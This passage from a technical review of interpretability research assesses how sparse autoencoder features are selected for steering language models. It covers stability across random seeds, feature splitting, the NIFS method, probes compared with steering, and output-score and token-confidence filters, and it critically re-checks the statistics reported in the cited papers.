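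Checking features on held-out data requires fewer assumptions. The experimenter selects features on one set of texts and recomputes their scores on another. Among 16,384 features with no real effect, the highest score will typically be about four standard errors above zero, but that feature's expected score on new texts is zero. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and a separate 1,755 for evaluation.

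These corrections do not help when both sets of texts share a flaw. If positive reviews in both sets are mostly about sports films, the sports feature will pass every test. A large sample can also make a tiny difference statistically significant, so a low p-value does not mean a feature is strong enough to be useful.

### Retraining the dictionary

A feature that passes every test in one SAE may not exist in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

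Dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, so interpretability does not show that a feature will reappear in another dictionary.

These SAEs were trained on the outputs of feed-forward layers, whereas most steering dictionaries use the residual stream. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and found more overlap. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Roughly half were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about a tenth were unstable (5% or fewer). This study compared only decoder directions, which makes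 a match easier.

Paulo and Belrose report that overlap between seeds falls as the dictionary grows. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) retrained a dictionary of only 15 features with five seeds and matched 93.3% of the features. But Gerasimov and colleagues found no uniform decline across the dictionary sizes common in steering. The table shows the share of stable features in some of their dictionaries.

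| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% |

The share of matching features can fall as dictionaries grow even if the smaller dictionary's features persist, because most of the added features may vary from run to run. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. Those roughly 2,900 features equal only about 2% of the largest dictionary.

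Feature stability also depends on the training method. In GPT-2, SAEs trained with a penalty on the size of activations had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but these SAEs explained only 83% of the variance. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active per token explained 89%, with about 10% of features unstable. Experimenters who compare ready-made dictionaries should also check whether they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope did, so a match between two of them is not independent evidence that a feature is reproducible.

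### Different features, same subspace

Two dictionaries can disagree on every feature and still produce the same steering vector. Take a part of the residual stream with three dimensions, and suppose that one SAE learns the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

while another learns

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

All six directions have length 1. The highest cosine between the two sets is 2/3, so no feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold. Yet the three directions in each set sum to (1, 1, 1).

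Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but their directions lay mostly in a subspace that did. The effective dimension of this subspace was about 59–65% of the residual stream's, compared with 80–81% for the stable features. The main directions from one run accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. They also reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 features shared a two-dimensional subspace, but caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

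This suggests comparing the final steering vectors across dictionaries, as well as the lists of selected features. If two SAEs yield different features but the resulting vectors have a cosine near 1, the disagreement is harmless. If the vectors also differ, at least one of them depends on chance details of how its SAE was trained.

Keeping only stable features is the stricter option. In GPT-2, unstable features fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. Unstable features also responded more often to spelling, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. They did not test whether stable features steer better.

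They also combined features from several runs into one dictionary. They pooled the decoder directions, dropping any with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained fewer unstable features. Its features were slightly easier to interpret (scoring 0.850 compared with 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two benchmarks that remove features and measure the effect. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs instead of one.

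### Consistent signs that are not causes

All these forms of agreement concern which features are active or which directions an SAE learns. A feature can consistently accompany a behaviour without causing it, so steering with that feature may not produce the behaviour.

Guo and colleagues prove that recorded activations cannot in general determine what an edit will do. For example, suppose that every recorded activation has the form (x, 0) and that the model's output, such as the log-probability of a word, equals x for each of them. The rules "output = x", "output = x + 5y" and "output = x − 5y" all fit the data perfectly because y is always zero. But adding a steering vector of (0, 1) changes the output by 0, +5 or −5, depending on which rule the model follows. Recording more activations with y = 0 would not show which rule is correct. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of a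 typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the recorded activations varied, though each group contained at most 11 prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten dimensions.

One example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, comes from Gemma 2 9B. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. A statistical importance test selected 39 features for the task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero was an edit only a quarter as large, but it raised the probability to 0.403, so this feature had been making "Turkish" less likely.

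More generally, association predicted the effects of edits poorly. Guo and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the recorded activations and used it to predict the effect of setting single features to zero. Among the edits that had any effect, the regression predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 17–35% of cases. Part of the shortfall probably comes from features that are inactive at the last token, for which the regression predicts no change. Gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in its activations, predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases.

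When Wong and colleagues tested LangFIR by removing the directions of the two strongest Portuguese features at a layer, the model became worse at predicting Portuguese text and hardly changed on other languages. The English features had passed the same filter, but removing them made almost no difference at most layers, even for English text. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its representation of English over many features, so the few that passed matter little.

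## Whether the highest-scoring features steer best

Ranking features by a statistic makes sense only if the top features change behaviour more than those further down. Liu and colleagues tested this for four selection rules by building steering vectors from different rankings, and from different parts of one ranking, and examining what the model wrote.

### Four rules on the same tasks

The four rules were the difference in means, the difference in firing rate, STA's intersection of those two tests, and the mutual information used in SpARE. Liu and colleagues label the firing-rate rule SAIF, although SAIF's own score counts only the pairs in which a feature switches on. They steered Llama 2 7B with a dictionary of about 131,000 features and Gemma 2 2B with one of about 65,000, on three tasks:

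- In knowledge conflicts, the model answers a question alongside a passage that contradicts what it has memorised. It succeeds if it answers from the passage.
- In sentiment, the model continues film reviews, and GPT-4o-mini rates how positive the continuation is.
- In detoxification, the model continues prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The success rate is the share of continuations that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, considers non-toxic.

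The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five random seeds. Each selection rule used roughly the number of features that had worked best for it. The probe row gives results for steering with the direction of a linear classifier (a probe) trained on the same activations.

| Method | Llama, conflicts | Llama, sentiment | Llama, detox | Gemma, conflicts | Gemma, sentiment | Gemma, detox |
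|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Probe | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Difference in means | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Firing rate (SAIF) | 68.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| Intersection (STA) | 70.0 | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
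| Mutual information (SpARE) | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

The choice of rule hardly matters on knowledge conflicts. On Llama, the four rules score within 1.5 points of each other, while the standard deviation between seeds is over 3 points. On Gemma, contrastive activation addition, which uses no SAE, does slightly better than all four.

The four rules differ mainly on sentiment. On Llama, mutual information beats the intersection by more than 20 points. On Gemma, the order of the rules is exactly reversed, with the intersection first and mutual information last. A smaller set of results for Gemma 3 12B, reported without error estimates, has the same order as Llama, from 67.2 for mutual information down to 56.7 for the intersection.

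The table gives little evidence that requiring agreement between tests helps. The intersection clearly beats both the difference in means and the firing rate only for sentiment on Gemma. For sentiment and detoxification on Llama, it does worse than either test alone, trailing the difference in means by at least 8.5 points. One possible reason is that the intersection discards features that fire on both sets of texts but much more strongly on one.

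### Two tests of the ranking

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of features, k, from 100 to 1,500. Success generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, and no rule kept improving as k grew. They take this as indirect evidence that the rankings are flawed.

The levelling off is weak evidence because a perfect ranking would also produce it, with each added feature contributing less than the one before. A fall is stronger evidence, but a vector built from more features is also usually longer, and an edit that is too large damages the output whatever it contains. On Llama detoxification, the difference in means scored abnormally well at large k because the model was producing meaningless text, which is rarely toxic. Liu and colleagues used k = 100 there instead.

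Their other test held k at 100. They kept the top 50 features, drew the remaining 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100 features.

On average, 25 of the 50 random features in these sets come from ranks 51 to 100, so a typical set shares 75 features with the original. There are about 10²⁹ ways to draw the 50, so it would be surprising if the ranking had found the best one. The best of 32 draws will also typically score about two standard deviations above their average by chance alone. The experiment does show that features just below the cut-off can often replace features just above it with little loss in performance.

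### Feature splitting

Liu and colleagues suspect that rankings miss good features because of feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites an early example from base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A small SAE had one feature for base64, while a larger SAE had separate features for its digits, letters and ASCII characters. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a split in Gemma Scope between words that start with an uppercase L and those that start with a lowercase one.

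Feature splitting happens because training penalizes active features. To represent a comma, an SAE could activate a general punctuation feature and a comma feature together. A single comma feature that includes the general part represents the comma equally well with half the penalty. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that when a dictionary is doubled in size, only about a third of the features in the larger dictionary represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

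Ranking features by their difference in means penalises concepts that the SAE splits across several features. Suppose one feature for positive tone would have an activation of 3 on every positive review and 0 on every negative one. If the SAE instead learns separate features for praise of the acting, the plot and the music, each with an activation of 3 on a different third of the positive reviews, each has a difference in means of only 1. A feature for exclamation marks with a difference of 1.5 would outrank all three, although their differences add up to 3.

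Chanin and colleagues describe a related problem, feature absorption, in which a general feature remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a feature for words starting with S fires on most such words but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction contains a little of the "starts with S" direction, and when Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the "short" feature's effect on the model's spelling answer disappeared. They found absorption in every SAE they tested. Absorption is a particular problem for selection rules that require a feature to be active on every example, because a single "short" disqualifies the general feature.

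### Adding the neighbours back

Neighbour Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS) is Liu and colleagues' attempt to recover the split-off features. It works with any of the four rankings:

1. Take the top 2k features as a pool.
2. Starting from the top of the ranking, add a feature to the core set.
3. Find the β features in the pool whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to it, and add them to the neighbour set.
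4. Move to the next feature, and stop when the core and the neighbours together number k.
5. Build the steering vector, reducing each neighbour's weight in proportion to its similarity to the closest core feature.

With k = 100, β = 3 and no shared neighbours, this gives 25 core features and 75 neighbours, so most of the set depends on similarity rather than on rank within the pool. But no feature ranked below 200 can enter, so NIFS cannot include a fragment that scored very badly. Liu and colleagues found that a larger pool did not help and sometimes made results worse.

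The next table gives the gain from adding NIFS to each rule, in percentage points.

| Rule | Llama, conflicts | Llama, sentiment | Llama, detox | Gemma, conflicts | Gemma, sentiment | Gemma, detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Firing rate (SAIF) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Intersection (STA) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
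| Mutual information (SpARE) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

All 24 changes are positive (the one shown as zero is a gain of 0.02), and fluency stayed about the same. The gains average 1.4 points, and nine are below one point. Liu and colleagues count 17 as statistically significant at the lenient level of p < 0.1, where chance alone would produce two or three. On Gemma 3 12B, NIFS improved 11 of 12 scores, by 0.9 points on average. The effect seems real but small, far smaller than the 20-point gap between the best and worst rules for sentiment on Llama. NIFS has an extra setting, β, which the team tuned separately for each task.

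The gains depend on choosing similar features. On Gemma detoxification, combining the core with random features from the pool scored 2 to 6 points below NIFS, and also below the ordinary ranking.

It is less clear that the neighbours are fragments of one concept. In a dictionary of this size, random directions would almost never have a cosine above 0.24. Liu and colleagues list ten neighbours of the top detoxification features, and six have cosines below that. Those six include most of the sensible matches, such as profanity as a neighbour of anger (0.20). The pairs with the highest cosines have no obvious connection. Two pairs have a cosine of 0.44: differing values in relationships with programming errors, and medical test results with punctuation.

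Neighbouring features could help with steering even if they don't share a meaning. *Look Before You Steer* measured the smallest coefficient at which each feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B at the same layer. The paper attributes this to steering one feature also moving the residual stream along its neighbours' directions, some of which promote the same behaviour. Adding overlapping directions also produces a longer vector, so some of the gain from NIFS may come from steering more strongly.

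### Good predictors that steer badly

Liu and colleagues offer another argument for similarity. They found that features' similarity to the probe's direction falls steeply with rank, although a few low-ranked features are also close to it. They infer that features close to the probe steer well. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because on Gemma the probe direction itself did very little on two of the three tasks. It raised success from 41.1% to 42.4% on knowledge conflicts and from 62.5% to 63.5% on detoxification. It did better on sentiment, raising success from 38.5% to 44.8%.

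In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked its SAE features by alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature, measured with gradients. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for probe alignment and 1% for 16 random features. Choosing features by probe alignment is therefore better than choosing at random, but it mostly finds features that have little effect on the model's answers.

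A feature can predict an output without affecting it if it duplicates the feature that causes the output. In a minimal example from Guo and colleagues, two features always have the same activation, but the rest of the model uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but steering with it has no effect. Every statistic based on activations gives the two features the same score, so ranking features by these statistics cannot show which one to steer with.

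Noise is another reason why a direction that predicts well may steer poorly. Suppose that positive and negative texts differ by 2 along one axis of the residual stream and by 0.5 along another, and that the variance within each set is 4 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second. If the axes vary independently, the best linear detector divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 2), whereas the mean difference is (2, 0.5). The detector relies mainly on the second axis because it has less variance. Adding the detector's direction to the stream would therefore move it mostly along the axis where the two sets differ less.

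Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters. They tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + rI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the two sets, Σ is the covariance within them, and I is the identity matrix. A large r gives the mean difference, and a small r gives more weight to axes with little variance within the sets. The experiments compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection. These were ordinary activation directions, but the result suggests that SAE statistics that reward reliable separation may not select the best features for steering.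 SDCV's score, for example, also divides a difference by a variance, although SDCV uses the score only to decide which features to amplify.

Steering can improve with only a small loss in detection accuracy. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers, the probes' median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma.

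A feature can also steer a concept without scoring highly for it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied a small artificial network whose true features are known. It found SAE features that never fired when their concept was present but could still steer it, so no statistic computed from activations could have identified them.

### Uncertainty and correctness

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, ran significance tests on features and then switched the features off. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B half of the MMLU exam, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities for the four answer letters. They found features for incorrectness by comparing confident wrong answers with confident right ones, and features for uncertainty by comparing uncertain right answers with confident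 right ones. They call features that passed both tests confounded. The table shows the effect in Llama of setting features to zero at the final token.

| Feature is more active on | Features found | Effect of suppression on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | 255 | Close to zero for 68% of the 137 tested; average change of −0.03 points |
| Uncertain answers only | 700 | A drop of 10.2 points for the most damaging single feature |
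| Both | 102 | A gain of 1.1 points when 55 were suppressed together |

In Gemma, 42% of the 195 incorrectness features tested made no difference to accuracy at all, and the average change was −0.01 points.

Patel and colleagues conclude that models track their own errors with features that play no part in the answer. The incorrectness features are poor evidence for that, because classifiers trained on their activations were close to chance at recognising wrong answers. The significance tests used p < 0.05 with no correction, and Llama's dictionaries hold about a million features in total. If only 10,000 of them fired often enough to test, about 250 would pass by chance, which is close to the number the study found. When Patel and colleagues split answers into confident and uncertain at the median, instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of the incorrectness features kept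 their label. The result does show that a significant difference in activation is a very weak criterion for choosing a steering feature.

The confounded features are a better example of features that predict accuracy but barely change it when suppressed. Three of them, all from layer 18, predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answering only the 53% of questions on which the classifier was most confident raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. Suppressing 55 confounded features raised accuracy on all questions by only 1.1 points, even though the team had already dropped any that reduced accuracy when suppressed alone. The same edit cut average entropy by 75%, so the model became far more confident while getting 37% of the questions wrong.

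### One feature, many effects

A feature that influences the output may not do so in the same way each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the logits (the model's scores for every possible next token) changed each time. If the changes all point in roughly the same direction, the feature acts like a fixed steering vector.

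They distinguish value-like features, which are tied to a fixed piece of information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever that word is. To find pointer-like features, they used a strict form of consensus selection on four tasks: copying, labelling, applying made-up rules and translating. A feature qualified if it fired on at least 90% of all examples and also on at least 90% of the examples within at least 90% of the groups of prompts that shared a template or a set of demonstrations.

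In one dictionary, removing the nine features selected for the labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But the effects of selected features seldom had a consistent direction. The table combines three types of SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

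| Pattern of logit changes | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 | 25 |
| Opposite directions on one axis, or several distinct directions | 0 | 26 |
| Other low-dimensional pattern | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern that the method could classify | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

This makes sense for pointer-like features, because copying "apple" and copying "car" raise the scores of different words, so a feature that helps with both can't act along a single direction. A fixed vector built from such features may well strengthen copying, but it can't specify which word to copy. Value-like features were more consistent, with 19% in the low-dimensional group, but only about one in 400 acted along a single direction. For example, removing a feature for France might favour another country in one sentence and another language in the next.

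These counts probably make steering look less predictable than it is. Hoang and colleagues compared changes across the whole vocabulary, so a feature could reliably make the few words an experimenter cares about more likely while its other effects varied. They also removed features that were already active, whereas steering usually adds features that are inactive.

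## Checking candidate features before using them

Recorded activations don't show whether a candidate feature will change what the model writes. Steering with each candidate and grading the answers does, but it is slow. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 features per dictionary this way, and each dictionary took 15 to 23 hours on two graphics cards. Three faster checks need no gradient training. The output score and the change in token confidence both rely on a single prediction of the next token, while decoder geometry uses only the SAE's weights.

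### The logit lens and the output score

A transformer makes its prediction by normalising the residual stream after the last layer and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. The logit lens applies these last two operations to a vector from earlier in the model, skipping the layers in between. For a decoder direction dᵢ, it is

ℓ(dᵢ) = W_Uᵀ LN(dᵢ)

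where LN is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The tokens with the highest logits are those the direction would promote if no later layer changed it. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20 for each feature. For the "hair" feature described at the start, the list begins with "hair", "Hair" and "hairs".

They use this list to distinguish two kinds of feature. Input features mainly detect patterns in the text, and output features mainly influence the next word. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on its list. The output score takes four steps:

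1. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record its prediction for the next token.
2. Amplify the feature with a steering factor of 10, and record the prediction again.
3. In each prediction, find the listed token with the highest probability p. If its rank is r in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, compute P = (1 − r/|V|)·p.
4. Subtract the first P from the second.

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. For "hair", the scores are 0 and 0.81.

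With a neutral prompt, P is usually close to zero before steering, so Arad and colleagues skip the first prediction to save time. The rank term also has little effect. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and a token with a probability of 0.01 can rank no lower than 100th, so its rank term is at least 0.9996. In practice, the output score is the probability of the most likely token on the list. This disadvantages features that promote many words. If a feature gives 20 related words a probability of 0.04 each, it scores about 0.04, although their combined probability is 0.8.

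Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. A feature with a low output score in the middle layers may still have an influence, because the layers that the logit lens skips may transform its direction.

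Few features score highly on both measures, and those that do often promote a word that follows their top token in text. One such feature has "contact" as its top token, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses".

Arad and colleagues first tested the filter by counting listed tokens in steered continuations of up to 20 tokens. The count averaged 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain comes from excluding early layers, since features from later layers averaged about 0.8 without any filter. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

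### Results on AxBench

AxBench is a more independent test because a judge model grades whether the text contains a named concept. Arad and colleagues used 500 concepts at each of two layers of Gemma 2 9B and dropped features whose output score was below a threshold.

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
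| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's headline two- to threefold improvement is measured against AxBench's reported scores. The right baseline is the paper's new run without a filter, because it used the same procedure as the filtered runs. Compared with that run, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, the unfiltered run had already achieved three quarters of the rise from AxBench's 0.140 to 0.470.

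Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Their scoring rule probably contributed too. Unlike AxBench, they averaged each grade over a concept's five test answers before taking the harmonic mean. Averaging first can raise a score, as in the earlier example of two unusable answers, but never lower it.

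Filtering also changes which concepts are included in the average score. AxBench pairs each concept with one SAE feature and mentions no replacement for features that fail the threshold, so their concepts almost certainly leave the average, though the paper does not say so or report how many remain. If 40% of features scored 0.6 and the rest scored 0.1, the average would be 0.3. Keeping only the higher-scoring features would raise it to 0.6 without making any concept easier to steer. If the dropped concepts counted as zero, the average would instead fall to 0.24. Filtered scores are therefore not comparable with AxBench's scores for other methods, which cover all the concepts.

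The filter is still useful for deciding which features to trust, provided that it ranks them well. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested this on 500 AxBench pairs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They plotted the average steering score against the share of pairs that a filter keeps, and compared the areas under the curves. Their own filter's area was 23.2% larger than with no filtering and 30.5% larger than the output score's, which puts the output score about 6% below no filtering. The test covered only one layer of a smaller model. The area also gives equal weight to every share of pairs kept, so a strict output-score threshold could still have helped.

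One possible reason is that the output score compares a feature with its own list of tokens, not with the concept the experimenter wants. Liu, Li and colleagues used an AI agent to describe what activates each feature and, separately, what amplifying it promotes. Among 215 features with reliable descriptions of both, the two meanings matched for only 29%. They were related but different for another 64%. For example, one feature responds to tourism but promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The team found no connection for the remaining 7%, including a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". Such a feature can have a high output score and still fail to produce the concept in its label.

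Jørgensen and Hansen obtained much better AxBench scores by changing the labels. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. Removing the output score filter changed the results only modestly. Without it, the selected features still steered better than random ones, even with the original Neuronpedia labels. A good match between a feature and labelled text may therefore help identify features that steer well, which is the purpose of the output score.

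### Whether interpretable features steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a judge model describe a feature from 15 excerpts and then predict which of 14 others would activate it. The score was the share of correct predictions. Ten of the 14 excerpts were random, and most features are inactive on most random text, so a judge that always predicted no activation would score about 71%.

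The team compared each SAE's average interpretability with its average steering score under AxBench's rule and found a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative among those with 520 or more.

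Choosing individual features by interpretability did not help much either. Steering with only the most interpretable tenth of features lowered the average score by 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 19% in Gemma 2 9B, but raised it by 10% in Qwen.

Vague labels may explain part of this. The judge grades whether a text contains the concept in the feature's label, and a text is more likely to contain it if the label covers almost anything. One Gemma feature, for the symbol π in mathematical expressions, had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0 out of 2. Another, labelled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", had an interpretability score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. That label fits nearly every English sentence.

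### The change in token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues propose a criterion that ignores which words a feature promotes. They amplify the feature on the prompt "From my experience," and measure how sharply the model's prediction concentrates on its k likeliest tokens:

C = −(1/k)(log p₁ + … + log p_k)

ΔC = C(after) − C(before)

Despite its name, token confidence (C) is lower when the model is more confident. By default k is 1, so C depends only on the top token's probability. If amplifying the feature raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, then ΔC = log 0.2 − log 0.8, or −1.39. Lowering it to 0.05 instead gives a ΔC of +1.39. A large change in either direction makes the feature a candidate. The exact edit is unclear, because the paper's main text describes leaving the other features unchanged, while its appendix describes setting them to zero.

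The table shows average AxBench scores for the 30 SAEs of each model.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports that token confidence improves on the output score by an average of 52.52%, but the table gives gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. The larger figure comes from subtracting percentages that use no selection, rather than the output score, as their base. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, token confidence improved on no selection by 146.28% and the output score improved on it by 74.87%, a difference of 71.41 percentage points. The differences for the three models average 52.52 points.

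Even the smaller gain is probably too high because of how the team chose the features. For each SAE, they formed several sets, such as the top one to five features in each direction or the most extreme 1% to 20%. They measured how well each set steered and reported the best, and the paper describes no fresh test of the winning sets. The output score had to use a set of the same size. Picking the best of several small sets raises the average even when the ranking is useless. For example, if one feature in ten has a steering score of 1.3 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.13. Drawing two features at random and keeping the better one gives an expected score of 0.25, nearly twice the average.

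Other details suggest that the comparison is noisy. When results are averaged by model and SAE design, the output score did better in 3 of 15 cases, including one by 0.389 to 0.143. In Gemma 2 2B, the result was 0.328 at k = 1, 0.264 at k = 3, 0.314 at k = 5 and 0.245 at k = 10, which is barely above the output score's 0.233.

After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell from 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42) to 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22). Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the features that steer most effectively. However, the two intervals overlap, and the interpretability score is still averaged over each SAE's original sample of 100 features, not over the selected ones. The new steering scores may also come from only a few features per SAE, which would add noise and weaken any correlation.

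The abstract also states that the correlation can become negative. The overall correlation was −0.07 in the paper's first version (2025), but that version compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selection. In the final version, the overall correlation is positive, and the negative correlations in some subgroups are not statistically significant.

### Crowded directions and the force they need

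The geometric check in *Look Before You Steer* predicts how large a coefficient a feature will need. The shortlist described earlier, based on firing rates and then on changes in the output, contained 75 to 300 features per setting. For each feature, the team tried eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20 on 100 safety-related prompts and recorded the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

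They then compared this coefficient with the feature's neighbour density, the average cosine between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest decoder directions in the dictionary. A negative rank correlation between the two fits the expected pattern.

| Model and layer | Depth in model | Features that never reached the threshold | Correlation, all features | Correlation, features that reached it |
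|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | 77% | 11% | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 92% | – | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0% | −0.19 | −0.19 |
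| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 50% | 13% | +0.28 | 0.01 |

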